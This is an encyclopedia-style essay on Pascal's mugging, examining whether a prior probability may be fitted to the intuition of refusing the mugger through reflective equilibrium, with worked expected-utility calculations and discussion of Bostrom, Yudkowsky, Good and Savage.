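# Reflective equilibrium between priors and decision intuitions in Pascal's mugging

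## Pascal's mugging and the judgements it sets against each other

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises in return a benefit so vast that, on the standard way of weighing risks, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify paying him. Most people judge that paying would be foolish. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs whatever a believer gives up on earth. The mugger promises only finite rewards, so objections to the wager that rest on problems with infinite quantities do not apply to the mugging.

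In Pascal's mugging, several plausible principles conflict with a firm judgement about what to do, and philosophers disagree about which should give way. One response treats the probability as the least secure of these. Nobody has a firm sense of how likely it is that a man in an alley has supernatural powers, whereas many people feel sure that more good outcomes are always better and that one should keep the wallet. On this view, one may lower the probability until it agrees with both judgements. Critics object that beliefs should determine choices, and that wanting to keep one's wallet is no evidence about what strangers can do.

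### Credence, evidence and expected utility

A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. A prior is the probability she gives to a hypothesis before she takes the evidence at hand into account. Bayes' rule connects the prior with the credence she should have afterwards, and its handiest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

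The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds of the hypothesis and counts as one bit.

Suppose a bag holds 64 coins, 63 of them fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and starts tossing it. The prior odds that she holds the two-headed coin are 1 to 63. Heads is twice as probable with the two-headed coin as with a fair one, so each head supplies one bit of evidence. After six heads in a row, the odds are 64 to 63, slightly better than even. If the bag had held 67 million coins, she would have needed about twenty more heads to reach roughly even odds. Evidence can therefore overcome a low prior, and each halving of the prior requires one more bit.

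Utility measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The online essay *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* gives a simple example with money, a bet on a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The expected gain is half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1. Declining gains nothing, so an agent who maximises the expected amount accepts the bet.

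Utility is unbounded if, for any finite payoff and any number n, there is another finite payoff worth more than n times as much (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*).

### The two original cases

The first version of Pascal's mugging appeared in *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The threat supposes that our world is a simulation on a computer in some larger world, and that the stranger has access to that computer.

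The arrows are the mathematician Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. A fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation.

The trouble arises because 3↑↑↑↑3 is enormous but takes only six symbols to write. One well-known way of setting priors assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. The stranger's magic powers greatly lower the story's probability, since a full description of them would be long. The number of victims lowers it almost not at all, because a very short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible,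 and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, near enough, 3↑↑↑↑3.

A familiar reply to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards belief there may be another who punishes it, so the infinite rewards on both sides cancel. This reply fails against the mugger because finite quantities cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. If paying makes the deaths even slightly less likely on balance, that small difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else at stake. Part of Yudkowsky's worry was that an artificial intelligence built to calculate this way would act on that difference, whereas a person would dismiss the threat.

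He did not claim a solution. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than hand over the five dollars, and that he might have an answer if he could formalise whatever inner criterion led him to that judgement. He also considered giving lower probability to hypotheses that require huge amounts of computation, and asked, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" The dispute over priors that lead to refusal is largely about that question.

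Two years later, Bostrom (2009) retold the case in *Pascal's mugging* as a dialogue with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay double the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow, then ten times the contents. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal reasonably replies that a man who might conceivably bring back 100 livres is far less likely to bring back 20,000.

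The mugger then changes his story and claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can provide any finite amount of utility. Pascal has already agreed that he measures utility in happy days of life, that his utility is unbounded, and that he is not averse to risk and does not discount the future. When pressed for numbers, he gives a credence of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) that the mugger has such powers, and one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes that night.

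The mugger makes his offer only after Pascal has settled on a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, or 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the exchange exactly fair, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 1. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸. Pascal therefore expects to gain 100 utils and give up 1, a net gain of 99, so he hands over the wallet.

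Strictly speaking, Pascal's figures are credences, not priors, because he has already seen and heard the mugger. The mugger even presents his pale face and black clothes as signs of his origin, but a liar could look the same, so this evidence provides few bits. The credence of 10⁻¹⁶ must therefore be small almost entirely because the prior is small.

Yudkowsky's case works because a very large number can have a short description, and it works even if the victim hears the whole threat before she assigns any probability. Bostrom's final offer is modest by comparison. A prior that halves with every bit of description already falls below 10⁻¹⁸ once a hypothesis takes 60 bits to describe, and a story about the Seventh Dimension may well take more. Bostrom's case works because Pascal commits to a probability before he knows the payoff he will have to multiply it by.

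Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compared this to a game. You name a number n, then I name a number m, and I win if m times 1/n is greater than 1. The higher number therefore wins, and few people would agree to go first. Baumann also noticed that Bostrom's mugger never objects to Pascal's earlier remark about the 20,000 livres. Pascal already had the right defence but dropped it when the talk turned to magic. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, leaves the advance commitment out of his version of the case, in which a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. He still finds that under expected value theory he should pay. The order of the conversation therefore explains why Bostrom's Pascal handed over his wallet, but correcting it does not solve the problem.

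### The break-even condition

Let c be the utility one gives up by paying, N the utility of the promised benefit, and p(N) the credence that paying will bring that benefit about. If the benefit might arrive anyway, p(N) is the difference that paying makes to its probability. Paying has an expected utility of p(N) × N − c, and simply keeping the money has an expected utility of zero. Refusing therefore maximises expected utility only if

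p(N) × N ≤ c

For Bostrom's last offer, c is 1 and N is 10¹⁸, so Pascal may refuse only if his credence is at most 10⁻¹⁸. His stated credence is a hundred times too high. The chance of sixty fair coin tosses all landing heads is about 10⁻¹⁸, which is extreme but not absurd as a credence for a story of this kind. Refusing Yudkowsky's stranger requires a credence of the order of one over 3↑↑↑↑3 or lower, and no everyday event has a comparably small probability.

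The condition assumes that the alternative to paying the mugger is keeping the money. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, points out that there are good arguments against assuming that giving to the mugger has the higher expected utility, given what else the money could do. If some other use has a greater expected utility, c rises accordingly and an expected-utility maximiser refuses the mugger. This may well be a sound reason to refuse, but it is a weaker defence of common sense, because the better use may itself offer only a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

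Pascal conceded a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the man will deliver on any promise whatever. Anyone who holds such a credence, q, must think that p(N), the chance of receiving N, is at least q for every N, so paying is the better bet whenever the promise is larger than c/q. Someone who means to refuse every finite promise therefore cannot hold a fixed q above zero, since q would have to be no greater than c/N for every N. The one way round this is that an outlandish promise may itself be evidence that the speaker is lying, in which case her credence in his reliability falls when she hears the sum, and the lower bound on p(N) falls with it.

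However, the credence must fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes probabilities that shrink more slowly than the reward grows, at the same rate, or faster. With a credence of 1/√N, a promise of 10¹⁸ utils gets a credence of only 10⁻⁹, but the product of the two is 10⁹ and keeps rising as the mugger raises his offer. With a credence of k/N, for some constant k, the product stays at k whatever he promises, and one may refuse every offer provided that k is no more than c. With a credence of 1/N², the product shrinks towards zero as the offer rises.

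*Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the same point in terms of logic. The mugger argues that for every probability P above zero there is a stake X large enough to make compliance worthwhile. That is true if P stays fixed while he chooses X. But if P is a function of X, one can consistently maintain that P(X) × X stays below some negligible amount for every X. In support, the post suggests that people might believe in an easy way to turn $10 into $20, but would doubt one that promised $200 and dismiss one that promised $2,000,000. The example shows that credence falls as promises grow, but not that it falls in proportion. In the discussion of the post, its author doubts that a proof of the proportional rule exists, so anyone who adopts the rule needs some other reason for it.

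### Four claims that cannot all be true

The conflict can now be stated exactly.

1. Value grows without limit: for any finite amount of utility, some possible outcome is worth more.
2. One should choose the act with the highest expected utility.
3. The probability of the promise does not shrink as fast as the promise grows, in the sense that p(N) × N eventually exceeds any fixed amount.
4. One should refuse the mugger however large his promise.

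The first three entail that one should sometimes pay:

- By claim 1, the mugger can promise a benefit of any size N.
- By claim 3, for some N the product p(N) × N is greater than the cost c.
- By claim 2, one should pay when he promises that N, which contradicts claim 4.

Beckstead and Thomas give a closely related proof. If value is unbounded, then for any sure payoff x and any probability p above zero, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x. A chance p of y then has a higher expected value than x for certain. Preferring an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain to any sure good is what they call recklessness and other writers call fanaticism.

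Their proof needs only the first two claims, because it holds the probability fixed while the payoff rises. It concerns which gambles are better than which, and leaves open whether anyone ever faces such gambles. A person could be reckless in this sense and never pay a mugger, provided her credences fell fast enough as the promised payoffs rose. This makes it tempting to adjust the prior, since she could then keep her money without changing her values or her decision rule.

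Classical decision theory supports the second claim, and Beckstead and Thomas describe expected value theory as the most common normative model for evaluating simple prospects. Part of its appeal is that the winnings of someone who takes many favourable bets tend towards their expected value in the long run. That argument is weak at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, because no one will take enough such bets for the long-run average to become relevant.

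The case for the first claim is mostly moral. If saving one life is good, it is hard to see why saving the next should count for less just because many others are already safe. Beckstead and Thomas allow that extra years of happy life for one person might have bounded value, though they are sceptical. They find it especially hard to believe that there is a limit on how bad things can get, because additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

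Claim 4 rests chiefly on a verdict-level intuition, the bare sense that a particular act should or should not be chosen. Kaczmarek would back slowly away and never give the offer a second thought. The essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* uses "Obviously I shouldn't pay in Pascal's mugging" as an example of how powerful such intuitions can be, but argues that they are not reasons. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* adds that the victim can be exploited, since a mugger who succeeds once can return with the same offer until his victim has nothing left, or demand that the victim bomb a building instead. These examples make the harm of paying vivid. But the victim thinks each exchange is worth making, so the charge of exploitation already assumes that the promises are as good as worthless, which is the point in dispute.

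Claim 3 concerns how likely things are, while the other claims concern what is worth having or doing. It also has the least direct support from considered judgement. Bostrom's Pascal says one in a quadrillion because the mugger insists on a figure, and he could have said one in a septillion just as sincerely. But priors based on description length make the claim true for threats like Yudkowsky's, and anyone who denies it is committed to a definite view of how fast credence must fall as the numbers grow, even when they are too large to picture.

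Each reply to the mugger abandons at least one of the four claims. Two of them reject claim 3, and the literature usually groups these together as the dogmatic response, which is to refuse because one's prior is extremely low or zero. Both can recommend the same prior, but for different reasons. The first chooses the prior at least partly because it leads to refusal, which one judges to be the correct choice. Its defenders appeal to reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting her principles and her considered judgements to each other until they agree. The second derives a low prior on grounds that do not mention the choice. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* summarises the best-known suggestion of this kind, made by Robin Hanson. He suggested that since only one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 could hold a unique power over that many others, the prior that one is that person should be correspondingly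 small.

Those who accept claim 3 can deny claim 1 by changing the values, for instance by putting an upper bound on utility. They can deny claim 2 by changing the rule, as Kaczmarek does when he permits an agent to ignore outlandish possibilities altogether. Or they can give up claim 4 and pay the mugger.

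## How reflective equilibrium would set a prior

Reflective equilibrium began as an answer to a question about logic. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference, given that people defend rules by citing the good inferences they allow, and defend inferences by citing the rules. Goodman accepted this circularity and held that people drop a rule when it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and drop an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up.

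Revision can change either a general principle or a judgement about a particular case. Suppose someone reasons that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it must have rained. When she learns that a cleaning lorry has just passed, she keeps her judgement about the street and gives up the general pattern of reasoning. Now suppose she feels that a roulette wheel is due to land on black after five reds. On reflection, she keeps the rule that earlier spins don't affect later ones and gives up the feeling.

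John Rawls named the method and applied it to moral principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts from considered judgements, which she forms when she is well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. She looks for principles that fit and explain those judgements, then adjusts both until they agree. She may revise even her firmest convictions, which are "provisional fixed points".

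Rawls also set aside judgements that a person makes hesitantly. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks this is a mistake. He imagines one principle that agrees with ten of a person's hesitant judgements, and a rival that agrees with only one judgement, which she holds with complete confidence. If she discards the hesitant judgements at the start, the rival wins, although the ten together might have outweighed the one. The mugging is similar, since one very firm verdict conflicts with many vaguer judgements about how likely things are.

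A person reaches a narrow reflective equilibrium when her principles fit her initial judgements after minor corrections. A wide one also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other subjects. Someone who lowers a prior until it permits her to keep her wallet, and then stops, has reached at most a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she would have to ask whether the new prior fits what she believes about probability, physics and the honesty of strangers.

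The philosopher Norman Daniels added an independence constraint, which requires a background theory to draw on judgements other than those that already support the principle. The encyclopedia's example is a person who believes that no one should be very badly off. She backs this up with the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices, but she holds that theory only because of her original belief. The theory therefore gives her belief no extra support. By the same standard, a prior that rests only on the judgement that one should refuse the mugger cannot count as a further reason to refuse him.

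### The procedure, step by step

Applied to the mugging, the method goes as follows.

1. **List the judgements.** They are the four claims that cannot all be true, about value, expected utility, probability and refusal. The last should be a judgement formed at home, since a person in an alley with a mugger is frightened and stands to lose money.
2. **Rank them by firmness.** People who favour a fitted prior put the refusal and unlimited value near the top and the claim about probability at the bottom.
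3. **Select the least firm**, which on this ranking is the claim about probability.
4. **Revise it as little as restores consistency.** Refusal requires p(N) × N ≤ c, where c is what one gives up by paying. The smallest change leaves the credence alone wherever it already meets that condition and lowers it to c/N everywhere else. Bostrom's Pascal could keep his 10⁻¹⁶ for promises of up to 10¹⁶ happy days, but would have to lower it to 10⁻¹⁸ for a promise of 10¹⁸.
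5. **Test the result on new cases**, such as smaller demands, other promises and ordinary long shots. If the new prior leads to a choice that seems wrong, the ranking is open again, and any of the four claims may be the one to go.

Bayes' rule then converts the credence from the fourth step into a prior. If the mugger's story makes his pale face and black clothes twice as probable as the alternatives do, the prior must be half the credence, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

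This is a conservative form of the method, because the strength of a person's initial commitments decides what she revises. Michael DePaul, whom Knight follows here, remarked that "perhaps a machine" could do the work once someone had recorded those commitments. He and Knight prefer a radical form, in which reflection may overturn a judgement however firmly the person first held it. Knight objects that the conservative form assumes we begin an enquiry with as much of the truth as we will ever have. On the radical form, a person could start out certain that she should refuse and decide to pay after considering the arguments. The ranking in the second step is therefore a starting point, and whoever relies on it still has to show that it survives the arguments against it.

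### Working back from a judgement to a prior

The backward step has a precedent in statistics. In *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) trace it to I. J. Good, who proposed the "device of imaginary results" in 1950. Good saw that one can use Bayes' rule backwards, fixing the odds after the evidence and calculating the odds before it.

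His example was extrasensory perception. Suppose a person guesses a series of random digits from 0 to 9 and gets every one right. Each success has a probability of 1 in 10 if she is merely guessing and is certain if she has the power, so a run of n correct guesses has a likelihood ratio of 10ⁿ. Few people can say what odds they give to extrasensory perception before seeing any evidence, but many can say what would convince them. If someone would think it more likely than not after 20 correct guesses, their starting odds must be above 10⁻²⁰, and if they would still think it less likely than not after three, those odds must be below 10⁻³.

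The same experiment works for the mugger. If he claimed supernatural powers and then named 18 random digits correctly, odds of 10⁻¹⁸ would rise to even. A person who would begin to take him seriously at about that point has roughly the prior she needs to refuse Bostrom's last offer. For Yudkowsky's 3↑↑↑↑3 victims, the required prior is so low that no run of digits anyone could write down would bring it to even odds. Few people would say they'd remain unconvinced by every such run, so Good's device supports the fitted prior for Bostrom's offer and counts against it for Yudkowsky's.

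Some statisticians regard reversing Bayes' rule as cheating, because an analyst could choose whatever prior leads to the conclusion he wants. The usual safeguard is to check whether the prior is plausible. According to *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020), Good worked back to a prior and considered the conclusion legitimate only if that prior was plausible.

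Held and colleagues describe a modern version called the Analysis of Credibility. The analyst takes a statistically significant result and works out how sceptical someone would have to be beforehand to remain unconvinced by it. One of their examples pools seven trials of corticosteroids in hospital patients with COVID-19. The odds of death among treated patients were 0.66 times those among the other patients, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.82. A sceptic could remain unconvinced only if she had been 95% sure before the trials that the true ratio lay between roughly 0.88 and 1.14. Doctors can then check whether anything known at that time justified being so confident that steroids make little difference.

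*Synthetic Priors* (2026) puts Good's idea in terms of past experience, arguing that every prior should be interpretable as the beliefs someone would hold after an imaginary experiment. A common type of prior for a success rate is equivalent to a certain number of imaginary trials and successes. A prior of 10⁻¹⁸ might then stand for having met a quintillion strangers with the mugger's story, one of whom kept his word. This gives the number a meaning and shows how much confidence a person claims by adopting it.

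In all these cases, though, the analyst starts from a judgement about what to believe. Good's subject, for example, says that she would believe in extrasensory perception after 20 correct guesses. The person facing the mugger starts from a judgement about what to do, and inferring a probability from it also requires assuming that she should maximise expected utility and that her utilities are right. Good's device is therefore a precedent for how to calculate a prior, but a weaker one for calculating it from a choice.

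### Savage's revision in the other direction

The statistician Leonard Savage faced a similar conflict in the early 1950s and resolved it the other way. The economist Maurice Allais had given him two choices between gambles. The gambles can be laid out as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which wins.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
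| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage took the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second. These preferences violate an axiom of his own theory. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either gamble, so on his theory they should not affect the decision. The two choices are identical on the other 11 tickets, so anyone who prefers the safe gamble in the first should also prefer the safer one in the second.

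Savage still felt drawn to his original preferences, but he reversed the second one and said he had corrected an error. The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) quotes the comparison Savage used to explain how a preference can be an error. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

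Reflective equilibrium permits both Savage's revision and the fitted prior, since it requires only that something be revised. Two differences help explain why people treat the cases differently. First, Savage had a reason to doubt his initial preference besides its conflict with the theory. Laying out the tickets let him see the choice in a new way, and his preference then looked like a mistake. The mugger's victim would need a way of seeing the offer that made keeping her wallet look like a mistake, and repeating the multiplication does not give most people one. Second, Allais stipulated the probabilities, so Savage could change only his preferences or his axioms. Nobody tells the victim how probable the mugger's story is, so she can also adjust the probability she assigns to it.

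### Fitting a curve to the refusals

Suppose, then, that she adjusts it. A convenient family of curves for her credence that the mugger will deliver N utils is

p(N) = k / Nᵃ

where k sets the overall level and a sets how fast credence falls as the promise grows. Multiplying by N gives the value of the promise, k × N¹⁻ᵃ, and she should pay when that exceeds the cost c.

| Exponent | Value of the promise as N grows | When she pays |
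|---|---|---|
| a below 1 | rises without limit | whenever N exceeds (c/k)^(1/(1−a)) |
| a equal to 1 | stays at k | always if k exceeds c, otherwise never |
| a above 1 | falls towards zero | only when N is below (k/c)^(1/(a−1)) |

When a is below 1, a very low k only raises the size of the promise the mugger has to make. If k is 10⁻¹⁰ and paying costs 1 util, the agent accepts any promise above 10²⁰ when a is 0.5, above 10¹⁰⁰ when a is 0.9, and above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ when a is 0.99. All three thresholds are negligible beside 3↑↑↑↑3.

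When a equals 1, she must accept every offer at a given price or refuse them all. This is too rigid for ordinary dealings, in which people often accept a modest promise and refuse an extravagant one from the same person. A steeper curve allows for that. With a = 2, k = 100 and a cost of 1 util, she gives a promise of 50 utils a credence of 4%, which makes it worth 2 utils, and she pays. A promise of 1,000 gets a credence of 1 in 10,000 and is worth a tenth of a util, so she refuses. (The formula applies only from N = 10 upwards, since below that it would give a probability greater than 1.)

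Her refusals therefore only put a ceiling on her prior, and every curve under it fits them equally well. If she revises her prior as little as possible, she ends up at the ceiling, where a = 1 and k = c. The ceiling depends on how much the mugger asks for. If he wants a wallet worth 1 util, k can be as high as 1. If he asks for a thousandth of that and she still thinks it foolish to pay, k can be at most 0.001. Someone who would refuse to pay any amount above zero has to set k to zero.

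### Single offers and the total expectation

Refusing every offer the mugger can name also achieves less than it seems to. Suppose the victim thinks a stranger will deliver exactly one prize from the series 2, 4, 8, 16 utils and so on, and gives the prize of 2ⁿ utils a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1. The stranger offers her tickets that each pay out for only one of the prizes. Each ticket has an expected value of 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ, or 1 util, so if each costs 2 utils, she refuses them all.

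Then he offers a single ticket that pays whichever prize comes up. Its expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, so no finite price is too high. This is the eighteenth-century St Petersburg gamble, and Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness in general leads to similar problems, whether or not one accepts expected utility theory. Making her more sceptical does not help, because if she multiplies each of those probabilities by 10⁻³⁰ and puts the rest on getting nothing, each separate ticket is worth 10⁻³⁰ utils and the sum is still infinite.

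Any act with some chance of leading to that ticket also has infinite expected utility. If this is true of both paying and refusing, the difference between their expected utilities is undefined. For her calculations to work, her prior must meet a convergence condition, which requires the sum of probability times utility to be finite over all the good outcomes and, separately, over all the bad ones.

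How steep a curve this requires depends on how many prizes are possible. If only powers of two can occur, the expectation is finite whenever a is above 1. If every whole number of utils is a possible prize, a must be above 2. An exponent of 1.5 would then give probabilities that can sum to 1, but the expectation would still be infinite. The curve with a = 1 fails as a prior over what the stranger might actually deliver, but it can still be coherent as a list of replies to different promises, because her credences in different conversations need not add up to anything. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* goes further and doubts that anyone can give a probability to the mugger's keeping whatever promise he makes, on the ground that infinitely many positive terms have no sensible sum. But the halving series above has infinitely many positive terms and adds up to 1.

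### One demand for $20 or 2,000 demands for a penny

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* recommends a = 1 for a reason unrelated to infinite sums. Its author, Gwern, imagines a mugger who asks for a penny instead of $20 and says he will ask another 1,999 times. Each request comes with a proportionately smaller promise, so the totals are the same. If credence falls faster than the promise grows, the small promises are so much more believable that the victim may pay $20 in pennies after refusing to pay it all at once. Gwern considers this inconsistent, because only the labels have changed, and claims that with a linear prior "there would be no such flip".

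That claim is wrong. If p(N) = k/N, every promise has an expected value of k, whatever its size. Suppose k is worth $1. She refuses to pay $20 for an expected return of $1, but she accepts each penny demand, which has the same expected return. After 2,000 penny payments, she has paid the mugger $20 and expects $2,000 back. She refuses the $20 demand but accepts the penny demands whenever k is between a penny and $20.

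In general, dividing an offer into 2,000 equal parts multiplies its expected return by 2,000ᵃ. The multiplier is 2,000 when a = 1 and 4 million when a = 2, so the effect is smaller for the linear prior than for steeper ones. The effect disappears only when a = 0, but then credence does not fall at all as the promise grows, and an agent with such a prior pays any mugger who promises enough.

Making credence depend on the promised return per dollar could repair the argument. A penny demand and a $20 demand that both promise a million times the stake would then get the same credence, and dividing the offer would change nothing. Gwern may have had this in mind, since he describes the linear agent as one who accepts or rejects muggings according to whether a constant is above or below 1. But the repair works for every curve, so the argument no longer favours the linear case. For example, if credence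 fell with the square of the return per dollar, the two demands would still be treated the same.

Whether the victim should treat the penny demands as separate depends on whether the promises are independent. If she knows that all 2,000 come from one man who will honour either every promise or none, her credence in each promise should equal her credence in the whole set. She then gives the same answer to both schemes, whatever the exponent. If the promises are independent, believing the small ones more readily than the large one is what it means for credence to fall with size.

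Gwern also favours the linear agent because she learns. Each broken promise lowers her constant, k, which limits her losses. If k halves after every broken promise and the mugger always asks for slightly less than the current k, he collects less than twice the starting k in total. But the same rule also limits the losses of an agent with a = 2, provided that none of her credences exceeds 1. If her k starts at 100, with payoffs measured in utils, the mugger can take at most about 34 utils.

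The penny mugger is still a useful test of a fitted prior. A person who set k just low enough to protect her wallet will repeatedly pay a penny to hear about the Seventh Dimension. She can lower k further, although the mugger can then lower his price too, or she can decide that a penny was never worth protecting.

### When consistency gives way

Reflective equilibrium does not force anyone to repair the prior. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Alexander (2011) applied the method to the mugging and gave up something other than the prior. He begins with Bob, who thinks ten years is a fair sentence for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Later, having forgotten that answer, Bob suggests five years for a hedge fund manager who steals $1 million. Shown both answers together, Bob will probably say that he was prejudiced and change them. Alexander concludes that people have many separate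 tendencies, including one towards consistency, and that the best they can do is seek an equilibrium among them.

In the mugging, Alexander finds that he must give up one of three beliefs: that the multiplication works, that he should not pay, or that he should always be consistent. He wrote that consistency looked like the weakest of the three "right now". This is an odd result for reflective equilibrium, which is a state of agreement among one's judgements. Someone who keeps all her judgements and tolerates the contradiction has put off reaching equilibrium. That may be sensible for a while if she expects somebody to find a better theory, and one reader defended Alexander's position on those grounds.

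Other readers of the post also traced the problem to the probability assigned to the mugger's promise, which is what the fitted prior changes. One questioned his own belief that he had "the slightest idea" how to calculate the probability that the mugger would follow through. Another suggested adjusting a prior by hand, giving less weight to huge and unfair universes until the mugging stopped working, though he found this unsatisfactory. A third said a friend had tried a mild version on a stranger, promising $50,000 the next morning in return for $5. After five or ten minutes of talking, the man almost handed over the $5, which he needed to get home. This is only an anecdote, and $50,000 is a modest promise by the standards of the problem, but it suggests that people's judgement against paying may be less firm when someone is trying to persuade them than when they consider the problem in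 the abstract.

### Reflective consistency is a different property

One can also ask whether an agent would approve of its own prior. Passing that test is much easier than reaching reflective equilibrium. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks which of its features a self-modifying AI would choose to keep. His example is Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he foresees that he would then kill them, and he objects to that now. A murderer offered the opposite pill could refuse it for a parallel reason. Both sets of values are stable under reflection, so we can't use stability to tell which is better.

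Yudkowsky argues that priors are stable in the same way. A Bayesian agent uses its own probabilities to judge any proposed successor. A successor with a different prior will sometimes choose acts that have lower expected utility by those probabilities, so the agent prefers a successor with the agent's prior, updated on the evidence the agent has seen. An agent that would pay the mugger therefore regards a prior that leads to refusal as a defect. Learning more physics would correct a false belief about gravity, but becoming more capable in general need not stop the agent from paying muggers.

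A person can find her own prior absurd because her judgement that she should keep the wallet does not come from multiplying probabilities by utilities. A pure expected-utility maximiser has no second source of judgement, so it has nothing to adjust its prior against. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, agreed that features such as the prior do not correct themselves, and proposed building systems that defer to people about them. Such a system might replace its interim prior with the one people would endorse on reflection.

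## The case for fitting the prior to the refusal

Reflective equilibrium does not itself require revising the prior rather than something else, so a defender of the fitted prior needs a reason to revise it. One reason is that the prior probability is the least firm element in the problem. A more ambitious argument starts from what people need to make decisions at all, rather than from the refusal to hand over the wallet.

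### An argument from the possibility of choosing

The argument has five steps.

1. One should maximise expected utility.
2. Utility has no upper bound, at least in ethics. If an act that affects N people is worth X, the same act affecting 2N people is worth 2X.
3. If some available acts have infinite expected utility, nobody can in practice choose by comparing expected utilities.
4. One should therefore adopt a prior that makes large utilities improbable enough to keep every expectation finite.
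5. If the world fits such a prior, one will decide well. If it does not, one was never going to decide well anyway.

Step 1 usually rests on two theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions ranks those gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Savage later proved a similar result without taking the probabilities as given.

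The philosopher Alan Hájek defends something close to step 2 in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He points out that length, volume and time have no upper limit, and that when a quantity does have one, as angles and probabilities do, we can normally say what the limit is and why. That is much harder for utility. He grants that one person can probably enjoy only so much, but he thinks each new person should count equally, however many there already are.

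Hájek's criticism of Pascal's wager also helps explain step 3. He points out that a person could toss a coin and believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as Pascal's. So does a plan to believe only if her ticket wins a lottery with a billion tickets. Whatever she does, she has some chance of ending up a believer, so all her options tie. If she gives any credence to infinite prospects later in life, she cannot even rank Chinese food above pizza for tonight's dinner.

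She could break the ties by choosing whichever act makes the infinite reward most probable. But then she would be breaking ties all the time, and ordinary costs and benefits would never affect her choices. Mathematicians have also devised number systems in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole, and these might restore the ranking. Hájek describes the mathematics as formidable, which is one reason for the words "in practice" in step 3.

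Given the first three steps, the probabilities are the only thing left to adjust. The argument is less open to the charge of motivated reasoning than simply fitting the prior to a verdict, because it does not use refusing the mugger as a premise. Refusal is supposed to follow anyway, because a prior that keeps the expected value of the St Petersburg gamble finite has to penalise large finite payoffs as well as infinite ones.

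### Finite expectations do not guarantee a refusal

The refusal does not come entirely free. Suppose a woman expects that a stranger who makes her a promise will name 2, 4, 8, 16 utils or some higher power of two, and she gives a promise of 2ⁿ utils a probability of 3/4ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1. She also thinks he has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his word, whatever he says. Before he speaks, the amount she expects to receive from him is

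10⁻¹⁶ × (3/4 × 2 + 3/16 × 4 + 3/64 × 8 + …) = 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ utils

This is finite and tiny, so her prior satisfies step 4. Then the stranger promises 2⁶⁰ utils, a little more than 10¹⁸. Her credence that he will deliver is still 10⁻¹⁶, so the promise is worth about 115 utils to her, and she hands over her wallet. Her expectations were finite beforehand because she thought huge promises would be rare, not because she thought they would be less credible than small ones.

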